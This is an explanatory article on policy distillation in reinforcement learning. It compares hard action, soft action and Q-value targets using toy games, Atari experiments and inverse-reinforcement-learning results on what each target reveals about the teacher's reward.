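# What soft action distributions and Q-value targets transmit from reinforcement-learning teachers to students

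## What can a reinforcement-learning teacher give a student to copy?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Once an agent performs well, its developers may want the same skill in another neural network, such as a smaller one that needs less computation to run, or one that combines the skills of several agents. They can record the outputs of the trained agent (the teacher) and train a new network (the student) to produce the same outputs in the same situations, without having to repeat the trial and error. This procedure is called distillation.

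*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) lists recordings of an expert teacher's behaviour, its probabilities for each action and its value estimates among the forms that transferred knowledge can take. A recording shows only which action the teacher took, whereas value estimates also show how it rated the actions it passed over. A student may not pick up this additional information, or behave any differently if it does.

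### The basic quantities in a small game

Suppose a game piece stands at a fork and can go left, ahead or right. If it goes left, it enters a passage where it can reach a gold coin worth 10 points with one more step. If it goes ahead, it immediately collects a silver coin worth 8 points. If it goes right, it enters a side room with two cupboards, one holding a bronze coin worth 5 points and the other empty. The game ends when the piece takes a coin or opens the empty cupboard.

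A *state* is a situation in which the agent has to act. The states here are the fork, the passage and the side room. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, and a *reward* is the number the game gives it at each step (0 for walking into the passage, 10 for taking the gold). In the standard formulation, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every action in every state.

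Most agents value later rewards less than immediate ones. The *discount* is the number, between 0 and 1, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, the gold is worth 9 points to an agent at the fork and the silver 8. With a discount of 0.7, the gold is worth only 7, so the agent does better to take the silver. The agent's preference at the fork therefore depends on both the rewards and the discount. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows the extremes in a corridor of three squares with a goal at one end. At a discount of 0, only the last step has any value. At a discount of 1, walking towards the goal and walking away from it have the same value in the middle square, since an agent that walks away can still reach the goal later.

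The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. At the fork, with a discount of 0.9, the Q-value of going left is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, that of going ahead is 8, and that of going right is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Q-values depend on the agent's policy as well as on the game. The value of 4.5 assumes that the agent will open the correct cupboard. An agent that opens one of the two at random can expect only 2.5 points in the side room, so its Q-value for going right is 2.25.

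The *state value*, V(s), is the reward an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. It equals the average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability of each action. At the fork, the state value is 9 for an agent that always goes left and 8.8 for one that goes left 80% of the time and ahead 20%. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s,a) minus V(s). For the agent that always goes left, the three advantages are 0, −1 and −4.5. Advantages keep the gaps between the Q-values but not their overall level, so an observer who sees only the advantages cannot tell whether the fork is a good place to be.

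Murphy notes that any finite problem of this kind has at least one optimal policy that involves no chance. At the fork, that policy gives "left" a probability of 1 and the other two actions 0, so its probabilities don't show that silver is better than bronze. If a teacher's probabilities do show such an order, it comes from something other than optimal play.

### Two kinds of teacher

The deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q-values and uses them to choose actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built it to play video games from the screen image, with one output for each available action (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). After every step, the algorithm computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward just received plus the network's current estimate of the value of the best next action, discounted by γ. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared gap between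 this target and the earlier estimate. In the fork game, the first piece to reach the gold moves the estimate for the passage towards 10, and a later visit to the fork moves the estimate for "left" towards 0.9 × 10 = 9. Murphy traces the same backward spread in the corridor, where a goal worth 1 gives the last square a value of 1 in the first round, the middle square 0.9 in the second and the first square 0.81 in the third. During training, the DQN usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes acts at random, so it also learns about side rooms that it later avoids. It stores past steps in memory and trains on random samples of them.

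A teacher's values depend on the rewards used in training, so it is risky to treat them as facts about the game itself. Because scores vary so much between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues' 2013 design replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Under that rule, each of the three coins at the fork gives a reward of 1. The silver is then worth 1, and the gold, which is one step further away, is worth 0.9. A DQN trained this way would prefer the silver, and a perfect copy of its Q-values would pass on that preference instead of the one in the original scoring.

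An actor-critic teacher has separate outputs for its policy and its values. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a single network has two sets of outputs: the probabilities of the actions (the actor) and one number, the estimated state value (the critic). To estimate an action's advantage, the agent plays a few steps, adds up the discounted rewards and the critic's estimate for the state it has reached, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the state where it began. The update makes the action more likely in that state if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For the agent that goes left 80% of the time, the state value is 8.8, so a trip to the gold, which brings in 9, raises the probability of "left", while a trip to the silver, which brings in 8, lowers the probability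 of "ahead". The critic learns from the same returns. Mnih and colleagues also gave the policy a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, to stop it from settling on one too early.

A teacher's design limits what a student can copy from it. A DQN outputs a Q-value for every action, but action probabilities have to be computed from those Q-values. An actor-critic outputs action probabilities and a state value, but no separate value estimate for each action.

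### Distillation and the rejected answers

The idea that a network's rejected answers are worth copying comes from image and speech recognition. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, considered a large classifier whose skill they wanted in a small one. Such a network computes a score, or logit, for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

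qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of label i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it.

Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" only a minute probability, but one still many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". The full set of probabilities, a *soft target*, shows which wrong answers the large network rates as more likely, and so something of how it generalises. This information is missing from a *hard target*, which is just the correct label. But the informative probabilities may be so small that they hardly affect the training loss. For example, one handwritten 2 might receive a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised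 the temperature of the large network until its outputs were reasonably soft, trained the small network to match them at the same temperature, and set the small network back to a temperature of 1 for use.

At high temperatures, matching the teacher's probabilities is also roughly equivalent to matching its logits as plain numbers, after subtracting each network's average logit. Let the student's logits be zᵢ and the teacher's vᵢ, with N labels, and let qᵢ and pᵢ be the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T. The gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If each network's logits also average zero on each example, the gradient is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), which is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits, up to a constant. At lower temperatures, the student largely ignores labels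 with very negative logits. Hinton and colleagues noted that this could help, because those logits may be mostly noise, or hurt, because they may hold useful knowledge.

### Three targets for the same state

In reinforcement learning, a DQN's Q-values can take the place of the logits. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) derived three targets from the same Q-values: the highest-valued action, the Q-values themselves, and a probability distribution over actions produced by applying a softmax with a temperature to the Q-values.

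| Target at the fork | Left (gold) | Ahead (silver) | Right (bronze) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard action target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft action target, temperature 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Soft action target, temperature 1 | 72.5% | 26.7% | 0.8% |
| Soft action target, temperature 10 | 39.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Q-value target | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |

The *hard action target* is the action that the teacher ranks highest, or the one it took. It would be the same whether the silver coin were worth 1 point or 8.9. The *soft action target* adds the order of the other two actions and, for anyone who knows the temperature, the size of the gaps between Q-values. Here the temperature is 1, and multiplying it by the logarithm of 72.5/26.7 gives the one-point gap between gold and silver. The soft target doesn't include the overall level of the Q-values, since adding 100 to all three would leave every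 percentage in the table unchanged. The *Q-value target* consists of the Q-values themselves, so it includes their level.

A "soft" target is effectively hard at a temperature of 0.1 and close to uniform at 10. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because classifiers tend to put nearly all their probability on one class. Rusu and colleagues expected that they would have to lower it, because Q-values are not probabilities and often lie close together.

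A student could also receive the same three percentages from a DQN or an actor-critic, but they would mean different things. A trained DQN that always takes its highest-valued action never goes for the silver, and the 26.7% in the table is an artefact of the temperature the experimenter chose. For an actor-critic, 26.7% would be how often the agent actually goes for the silver.

A student can also copy the teacher's internal activity. In *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a student on soft action targets and, in some experiments, also on the activity of the teacher's last hidden layer. They compared training on action targets to telling a student how to act, and training on hidden activity to telling it why. The comparison is loose, because Q-values also give a kind of reason for an action, the reward the teacher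 expects from it, and hidden activity may not correspond to anything an observer would recognise as a reason.

### The states are a separate choice

Each target applies to a particular state, so a distillation method must also determine which states the student trains on. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) separates this choice from the choice of loss. Its comparison of methods lists the policy that generates the experience in one column and the loss that the student minimises in another. In *teacher-driven distillation*, the teacher acts and the student trains on the states the teacher visits. In *student-driven distillation*, the student acts and the teacher supplies targets for the states the student visits. Either arrangement works with hard, soft or Q-value targets.

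The same separation holds for language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat the states the student generates and the information the teacher provides as distinct parts of a method's design. The experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) isolate the role of the states by changing only which model writes the training text, while the loss compares the same two distributions in both conditions.

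A teacher that always goes left at the fork produces records of the fork and the passage, and none of the side room. Although the teacher may have learned which cupboard holds the bronze coin, the student never receives a target for the side room. The Q-value of 4.5 for going right summarises what the side room is worth but doesn't indicate what to do there.

Experimenters can choose states and targets independently, but how much a student can learn from the data depends on both. Suppose that the coins change places from one game to the next and that some games have no gold coin. When only silver and bronze are present, at equal distances, the hard target is the move toward the silver. Over enough such games, hard targets alone show the order of the coins, which a single hard target at one fork cannot do. A comparison between kinds of target is therefore informative only if both are tested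 on the same states.

### Three meanings of "transmitted"

Whether a target transmits the teacher's preferences depends on what "transmitted" means, and at least three meanings are in play.

The targets *contain* a preference if someone with the data could infer it, given whatever they need to know about the temperature, the discount and the rules of the game. This doesn't depend on whether a student is ever trained on the targets. For example, someone could infer the order of silver and bronze from the soft target at temperature 1, but not from the hard target at the same fork.

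A preference is *reproduced* if the student's outputs match the teacher's. An experimenter can test this by comparing the two networks state by state, preferably including states not used in training. A student can fail to reproduce a preference that its targets contain. If it gives going right a probability of 0.2% instead of the teacher's 0.8%, its loss barely increases, and a small network may lack the capacity to represent such a detail.

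A preference is *pursued* if the student acts on it when circumstances change. Suppose that a student has matched all three percentages at the fork exactly, and that the experimenter then swaps the gold and silver coins in full view. A student that pursues gold now goes ahead, while one that has only learned a response to forks still goes left 72.5% of the time. Blocking the left turn would be a weaker test because both students would then go ahead, one to get the best remaining coin and the other because "ahead" was next in the list it copied. The experimenter also needs to run the swap test on the teacher. If the teacher still goes left, it was not pursuing gold in this sense either, and the targets did not cause the student's failure to do so.

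## What did the first comparisons of targets on Atari games find?

In 2015, two groups trained students on the outputs of DQN teachers that played Atari games. Rusu and colleagues compared all three kinds of target, and Parisotto and colleagues used soft action targets to teach one network several games at once. Both groups judged students by their game scores, which are indirect evidence about preferences because two agents can reach the same score through different choices. Neither group ran a test like swapping the coins in full view.

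### Three losses on the same records of play

Rusu and colleagues trained one DQN per game as the teacher, then froze it and recorded its play. The teacher took its highest-valued action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, which made the recordings more varied. Each record contained the recent screen images and the teacher's Q-value for every action. A student trained on 500 hours of this play, less than half of what the teacher had needed. In the comparison of targets, every student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly.

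For a given state, let q(a) be the teacher's Q-value for action a, a* the action with the highest Q-value, and z(a) the student's output. Let π(a) be the student's probability for the action, which is the softmax of its outputs. The three losses for that state are:

Hard action target: −ln π(a*)

Q-value target: Σₐ (q(a) − z(a))²

Soft action target: Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/π(a)), where p(a) = exp(q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/T)

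The first loss, the negative log likelihood, approaches zero as the student puts all its probability on the teacher's best action. The second, the squared error, is zero only if the student outputs the teacher's Q-values. The third, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The temperature T applies only to the teacher. At T = 0.01, a student that matched its targets perfectly would have outputs 100 times as far apart as the teacher's Q-values, and adding the same constant to every output would not affect the match. An observer can therefore read only the squared-error student's outputs directly as expected rewards.

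Many Atari games are so predictable that an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves from a few starting points. To rule this out, Rusu and colleagues took 100 positions per game from human experts' play, let the agents continue from there for up to 30 minutes, and counted only the points scored after that starting position. The training data included no human play. The test shows whether a student can handle positions that came from neither its own play nor its teacher's, with the rules and rewards unchanged.

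### Scores in four games

| Student's target | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value target | 33.9% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 122.2% |
| Hard action target | 77.6% | 101.4% | 94.9% | 147.6% |
| Soft action target | 94.7% | 103.5% | 100.9% | 155.0% |

Soft action targets came first in every game, hard action targets second and Q-value targets last, but the margins varied widely. The Freeway and Pong teachers already played almost perfectly, and the students' game scores there differed by only about one point. Most of the disadvantage of Q-value targets came from Breakout. Over the four games, the geometric mean of the students' scores relative to their teachers' was 79% for Q-value targets, 102% for hard targets and 111% for soft targets. Without Breakout, the means were 105%, 112% and 117%, so even the Q-value students outscored their teachers on average.

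Four games are too few to establish a general ranking. If hard and Q-value targets worked equally well, hard targets would win all four games by chance one time in 16. Rusu and colleagues also chose the soft-target temperature on these games, after trying 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while the other two losses have no temperature to adjust. They don't report how much scores varied across training runs for this comparison. Changing only the student's size changed its score by about as much as changing the target did. A soft-target student with a quarter of the parameters scored 105.6% in Breakout and 129.6% in Q*bert. A later comparison in chess favoured value targets.

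Game score is also a poor measure of how closely a student copies its teacher. The Q*bert student earned 155% of its teacher's points, so it must have acted differently in at least some of the states that affect the score. Rusu and colleagues attribute such gains to regularisation, meaning that the student learns a smoother version of the teacher's policy without some of its errors.

### Why small differences in value matter

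Rusu and colleagues report that the squared-error students played worse even though their squared error fell as it should during training. They attribute this to the often very small gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. A student can closely match every Q-value and still rank those two actions in the wrong order. The gap is small when rewards are rare, and also because a DQN in these experiments chose an action 15 times per second of play, so a single choice usually changed the expected reward very little. The teacher's own estimates also contain errors.

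Suppose a teacher's Q-values for three actions are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.20. One student swaps the first two values and picks the wrong action. Another gets the first two right but rates the third at 0.50, which doesn't affect its choice. The table gives the loss for each student. The KL columns use the same softmax temperature for teacher and student to keep them on the same scale.

| Student's values | Action chosen | Squared error | KL, temperature 1 | KL, temperature 0.01 |
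|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 1.00, 0.20 | Second | 0.0008 | 0.00016 | 1.5 |
| 1.00, 0.98, 0.50 | First | 0.09 | 0.0072 | about 10⁻²² |

Squared error penalises the harmless mistake over 100 times as heavily as the one that changes the choice. KL divergence at temperature 1 also penalises the harmless mistake more heavily, but by a smaller factor. At temperature 0.01, nearly all of the loss comes from the mistake that changes the choice.

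The probabilities show why. At temperature 1, the teacher's three actions get about 0.41, 0.40 and 0.18. At 0.01, they get about 0.88, 0.12 and 10⁻³⁵. The low temperature magnifies the small difference between the nearly tied first two actions and leaves the third with almost no probability. Adding 5 to every Q-value changes neither distribution, but it would add 75 to the squared error of a student that had not learned the increase. This illustrates a second difficulty with Q-value targets, which Rusu and colleagues had expected before the experiment. Q-values have no upper limit, and their scale can be unstable and hard to learn.

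Hard targets have a different weakness. They treat the second action, at 0.98, as just as wrong as the third, at 0.20. This would be harmless with a perfect teacher, since always taking the best action is optimal. But if the teacher's estimates are off by 0.02 or more, the order of the first two actions may be due to chance, and a hard target still trains the student to put all its probability on the first. Rusu and colleagues suggest that this amplifies the noise in the teacher's learning. A soft target of 0.88 and 0.12 preserves some uncertainty about which action is better.

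Hinton and colleagues used high temperatures for image classification, but with the Atari teachers, sharpening the targets with a temperature of 0.01 gave the best scores. Sharpening also effectively removes most of the information about clearly inferior actions. In principle, anyone who knows the temperature can still recover it from the targets, but reproducing it has almost no effect on the student's loss. If the student gives the third action a probability of one in ten million, its loss rises by about one ten-millionth. Any action whose Q-value is more than 0.1 below the best gets a probability of less than one in 20,000, whether it leads to a slightly lower score or to the loss of the game. A good score for a soft-target student is thus evidence that it has learned to choose between close contenders, but little evidence of how it ranks the rest.

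### Smaller students and several games at once

Rusu and colleagues used soft targets in most of their remaining experiments. Over ten games, students with 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters reached a geometric mean of 108.3%, 101.7% and 83.9% of the teacher's score. Their explanation is that a DQN needs spare capacity while it learns because it has to represent a series of improving policies, whereas a student has to represent only the last one. Results varied widely between games. In Space Invaders, the three students scored 78.6%, 49.4% and 20.9%, while even the smallest reached 137.4% in Seaquest.

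They also trained single networks on Freeway, Pong and Q*bert together, with a separate output section for each game. A network trained directly with DQN reached 83.5% of the three specialised teachers' scores. Students reached 105.1% with hard targets and 116.9% with soft ones. The advantage of soft targets came from Pong and Q*bert, since hard targets did marginally better in Freeway. All three games were among the four in the first comparison, so the result adds little independent evidence about which target is better.

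A single network four times the size of a teacher, trained on ten games with soft targets, scored 89.3%. Scores on individual games ranged from 31.8% in Space Invaders to 154.7% in Seaquest. In preliminary attempts, a DQN trained directly on the same ten games did no better than chance on most of them. Copying finished policies was evidently much easier than learning ten games from reward with the methods of the time.

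### Actor-Mimic and the problem of unequal scales

Parisotto and colleagues also wanted one network for many games, and their method, Actor-Mimic, uses a specialised DQN as the teacher for each game. They avoided Q-value targets because the range of Q-values can differ widely between games. With a discount of 0.99, a game that gives one point at every step has a state value of 100, while a game that gives one point every hundred steps has a value of about 1 on average. A 10% error produces a squared error of 100 in the first game and 0.01 in the second, so a network that learns both will mainly fit the first. Parisotto and colleagues report difficulty with copying values directly but give no scores for this, so their experience is weaker evidence against Q-value targets than the four-game comparison.

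Their solution was to turn each teacher's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and to train the student with the cross-entropy loss:

−Σₐ p(a) ln π(a)

This equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The entropy doesn't depend on the student, so for the same targets the two losses change the student in the same way.

The softmax keeps all targets between 0 and 1, but it doesn't entirely remove the differences in scale between games. Parisotto and colleagues used a temperature of 1 throughout. With two actions, a gap of 5 between the Q-values then gives targets of 99.3% and 0.7%, while a gap of 0.05 gives 51% and 49%. The student therefore receives nearly hard targets in games with large gaps and nearly uniform ones in games with small gaps.

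A temperature of 1 is also 100 times the value Rusu and colleagues chose after trying both. The two sets of experiments used different selections of games and different starting positions for the tests, and Parisotto and colleagues trained on states from the student's own play. Their results therefore show that a student can learn to play from fairly flat targets under some conditions, but not which temperature is better.

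The main test used eight games and a student the same size as a single teacher. The student's mean score was 288% of the teacher's in Atlantis, 127% in Breakout, 109% in Enduro, 94% in Boxing, 78% in Pong, 68% in Space Invaders, 59% in Crazy Climber and 28% in Seaquest. Parisotto and colleagues describe this as close to expert level in seven of the eight games, which is generous for Crazy Climber and Space Invaders. The Atlantis figure is high largely because the teacher was erratic, with a mean score of about 57,000 late in training but a best of 541,000. The student's best score in Atlantis was 108% of the teacher's best.

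Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the DQN teacher for Seaquest may have been hard to imitate because it played badly by human standards. The results of Rusu and colleagues count against that explanation. Their DQN was also far from expert at Seaquest, but all of their soft-target students beat it, including the one that learned ten games. The temperature, the training states or the competition between games within one network could each explain why the two groups' results differ.

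### What carried over to new games

A teacher's hidden layers compute features, which are intermediate quantities such as the position of a ball. When Parisotto and colleagues had the student match these as well, they added a second loss:

‖f(h_student(s)) − h_teacher(s)‖²

Here h is the activity of the last hidden layer in state s, and f is a linear map that learns to predict the teacher's activity from the student's. The second loss had a weight of 0.01 relative to the first. If the prediction were perfect, the student's hidden layer would contain all the information in the teacher's. A DQN computes its Q-values from that layer with a final linear layer, so the student's features would also contain the teacher's Q-values, including the overall level that the softmax removes. But the student never receives the teacher's final layer, and this loss doesn't train it to use the features as the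 teacher does. This is another reason to doubt that matching features teaches the student why the teacher acts as it does.

Parisotto and colleagues then tested whether the students had learned anything useful for other games. They trained larger networks on 13 games, removed the final layer, and used the rest to initialize a DQN for each of seven new games. Each DQN then learned from its game's rewards as usual. The table compares these DQNs with ones that started from random weights.

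| New game | After 5 million frames: random / policy / policy and features | After 10 million frames: random / policy / policy and features |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 203 / 309 / 173 | 259 / 311 / 226 |
| Gopher | 1,820 / 1,029 / 1,028 | 1,539 / 1,142 / 982 |
| Krull | 6,754 / 7,277 / 7,665 | 6,005 / 7,835 / 6,923 |
| Road Runner | 26,639 / 23,391 / 18,099 | 31,647 / 31,416 / 23,342 |
| Robotank | 21.1 / 16.9 / 17.6 | 34.0 / 23.0 / 23.3 |
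| Star Gunner | 1,508 / 4,000 / 36,070 | 45,322 / 53,642 / 56,839 |
| Video Pinball | 10,383 / 57,114 / 15,409 | 11,893 / 123,337 / 26,379 |

Pretraining produced clear gains in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball but slowed learning in Robotank. Parisotto and colleagues point out that Pong, one of the 13 training games, shares a ball and a paddle with Breakout and Video Pinball. A network that can already locate a ball needs less time to learn how to respond to it. Robotank, a three-dimensional game seen from inside a tank, resembles none of the training games. Adding feature matching helped greatly in Star Gunner but did worse than copying the policy alone in Breakout and Video Pinball.

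These results are evidence about features but have little bearing on preferences, because the experimenters discarded the layer that turned features into choices, and the new game's rewards then determined which outcomes the agent sought. In Krull, for example, the pretrained DQNs and the untrained one all learned to lose the first stage on purpose, run to a stage with a spider's web, and jump about there for a very high reward.

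The results also do not show that soft targets caused the gains. The transfer experiment did not include a student trained on hard targets, and such a student would also have to locate the ball in Pong. To test whether a preference had carried over, an experimenter would have to keep the final layer, withhold any new reward, and see which outcomes the student pursued in a changed game.

### Later tests of soft and hard targets

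In 2019, Mckinstry, Esser and colleagues at IBM published the closest repetition of the 2015 comparison, *Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop*. They trained students for a low-power chip on which each neuron outputs only 0 or 1 and each connection has one of three strengths. They used the same ten games as Rusu and colleagues, and teachers trained with an improved version of DQN. For networks that fill one, two and four chips, hard targets gave 69.3%, 81.5% and 94.3% of the teacher's score on average, and soft targets gave 76.7%, 87.2% and 98.2%. Soft targets did better at every size, though their lead shrank from about seven points to four as the students grew. These results on ten games are stronger evidence for the advantage over hard targets than the earlier results on four. Mckinstry and colleagues did not repeat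 the test of squared error, because they expected such restricted networks to be inefficient at predicting continuous values. The evidence that Q-value targets do worst therefore still comes from the original four games.

They also tried several temperatures on four games, with these scores relative to the teacher:

| Temperature | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0% | 95.8% | 60.6% | 31.6% |
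| Beamrider | 26.5% | 100.1% | 94.2% | 61.8% |
| Q*bert | 105.0% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 89.8% |
| Space Invaders | 80.9% | 80.4% | 73.8% | 66.9% |

A temperature of 0.01 did best overall, as it had in 2015, but 0.05 was better in Q*bert, marginally better in Space Invaders, and useless in Breakout. Scores fell in all four games when the temperature was lowered from 0.01 to 0.001. In the three-action example, a temperature of 0.001 gives the second action a probability of about two in a billion, so the target is effectively hard. The drop in scores therefore supports the view that soft targets are useful because they carry information about near ties.

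Sun and Fazli (2019), in *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the soft targets but also tested the KL divergence in reverse, with student and teacher exchanged. The usual direction heavily penalizes a student for ignoring an action to which the teacher gives some probability, and the reverse penalizes this much less. With a target of 0.88 and 0.12, a student that puts all its probability on the first action has an infinite loss in the usual direction and a loss of only 0.13 in reverse. The smallest of the three students in this comparison, with 3.7% of the teacher's parameters, had a higher mean score with reverse KL in six of seven games. A small network may play better if it can ignore the teacher's second choices. Sun and Fazli also trained their students on the game's own rewards, so the scores don't isolate what came from the teacher.

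### Temperature and the quality of the teacher

Some teachers' outputs can be copied without sharpening. In *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019) copied the action probabilities of actor-critic teachers without a temperature, reasoning that such teachers already act somewhat randomly. Across ten Atari games, students with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters reached 94% of its score, while networks of the same size trained on reward reached 88%. For still smaller networks, the figures were 85% and 84%, so distillation barely helped. Green and colleagues did not compare kinds of target.

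Low temperatures remained standard for DQN teachers, and *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) describes values below 1 as the usual choice in policy distillation. But a fixed setting of 0.01 has not proved reliable as a general rule. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used a DQN to speed up the training of a more advanced agent, and applied the same temperature to teacher and student. A temperature of 0.1 worked better than 1 with a teacher trained on 400 million frames, but 1 worked better with a much weaker teacher trained on 20 million. A sharp target trains the student to follow the teacher's first choice, which helps only if that choice is usually right.

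In this method, the student also learns Q-values from the game's rewards, and the imitation loss gradually fades out. At first, the teacher's probabilities influence how the student's Q-values rank the actions, while the rewards determine how high those values are. The rewards eventually override the teacher's ranking. The student may therefore end up with preferences that its teacher did not have, which Agarwal and colleagues intend because they want the student to improve on the teacher.

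*A Knowledge Distillation-empowered Adaptive Federated Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Domain IoT Applications* (2025), which is about scheduling computing tasks for networked devices, instead softens the Q-values with a temperature above 1 so that the student learns how the teacher ranks the inferior actions. Hinton and colleagues originally gave the same reason for softening. In the three-action example, a temperature above 1 would give the third action more weight than the 0.18 it has at temperature 1, and would make the first two even harder to tell apart. Which temperature is better depends on whether the student needs to know which action is best or how bad the others are.

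### Value targets beside policy targets

The problem Parisotto and colleagues had with unequal reward scales turned out to be avoidable. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single actor-critic network on 57 Atari games directly from reward. For each game, the algorithm keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns, and the network learns values on that normalised scale. When these statistics change, the algorithm adjusts the last layer to keep the unnormalised value estimates the same. With the games' original rewards, this method raised the median score from 0.3% of human level to 107%.

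Hessel and colleagues used no teacher, and their network estimated state values instead of a separate value for each action. Normalisation also addresses only one of the two difficulties with Q-value targets. Dividing the Q-values 1.00, 0.98 and 0.20 by any constant leaves the gap between the first two 40 times smaller than the gap between the first and the third, so squared error still gives it very little weight.

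Later designs often reintroduce values as a second target. In the student-driven baseline of *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024), the student matches the teacher's action probabilities through KL divergence, and a separate value network matches the teacher's state value through squared error. The state value supplies the overall level of value, which action probabilities omit, and the choice of action no longer depends on the accuracy of a value estimate. The 2025 scheduling framework also adds a value loss to its softened policy targets. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KL divergence as the more common policy loss when the teacher's policy is stochastic, and regression to the teacher's logits or probabilities as an alternative.

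Rusu and colleagues' original loss is also still in use. Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues at the telecommunications company Ericsson applied it in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) to a DQN that chooses among 28 ways of encoding data for a phone connection, depending on signal conditions. The smallest student had about 3,500 parameters, compared with the teacher's 105,000. In three simulated test scenarios, its data rate stayed within 1% of the teacher's, while a network of the same size that learned from reward fell short by 10% to 25%.

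Khosravi and colleagues measured performance and also compared how often the teacher and students chose each of the 28 options. The distributions matched closely. This comparison is a better test than game score of whether students reproduce the teacher's behavior, but two agents can choose each option at the same rate overall and still use it in different situations.

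## How much of the teacher's reward does each kind of target contain?

Game scores measure how well a student plays, but not which outcomes its teacher's outputs favoured. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, addresses this more directly. Its theorems about policies and Q-values also apply to the targets that experimenters compute from them. Here, a target contains a preference if a perfectly competent observer could infer that preference from it. The theorems concern what such an observer could infer, not what a student learns.

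The theorems assume that the teacher's outputs are exact and available in every state, and that the observer knows the discount factor and the dynamics (the probability that each action leads to each next state). They do not establish how closely real networks meet these assumptions.

A game with two decisions is enough to show most of the results. At the start, an agent can choose "safe", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, or "detour", which gives 0 and leads to a far room. There it can choose "collect", which gives 2, or "skip", which gives 0, and both end the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to take the detour and collect, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the start.

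### Q-values give back the reward

A Q-value is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. Moving one term to the other side gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

If the teacher always takes its best action, V(s′) is the largest Q-value in the next state, so an observer with all the Q-values knows everything on the right-hand side. If the teacher follows some other policy, an observer who also knows that policy still knows everything on the right-hand side.

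In the example, the Q-values are 1 for "safe" and 1.8 for "detour" at the start, and 2 for "collect" and 0 for "skip" in the far room. The reward for the detour is therefore 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The other three actions end the game, so their rewards equal their Q-values. The calculation needs the Q-values of both states, because an observer who had only those at the start could not tell whether the detour gives a reward of 1.8 immediately or leads to a state worth 2.

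*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-values determine the expected reward of every action in every state, and nothing more about the reward. This holds for the Q-values of an optimal policy, any other known policy, or a teacher that also receives a bonus for random behaviour. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it equals the expected reward, so Q-values identify it uniquely.

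### Soft targets leave one number free in each state

As at the fork, the gaps between the Q-values in a state follow from the soft action target and its temperature T:

T ln(p(a)/p(b)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

At a temperature of 1, the targets in the example are 69.0% for "detour" and 31.0% for "safe" at the start, and 88.1% for "collect" and 11.9% for "skip" in the far room. The log-probabilities of the two actions differ by 0.8 at the start and by 2 in the far room. An optimal teacher's best action has an advantage of 0, so the observer can work out that "safe" has an advantage of −0.8 and "skip" has an advantage of −2.

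A Q-value is an advantage plus a state value, so the formula for the reward becomes:

r(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

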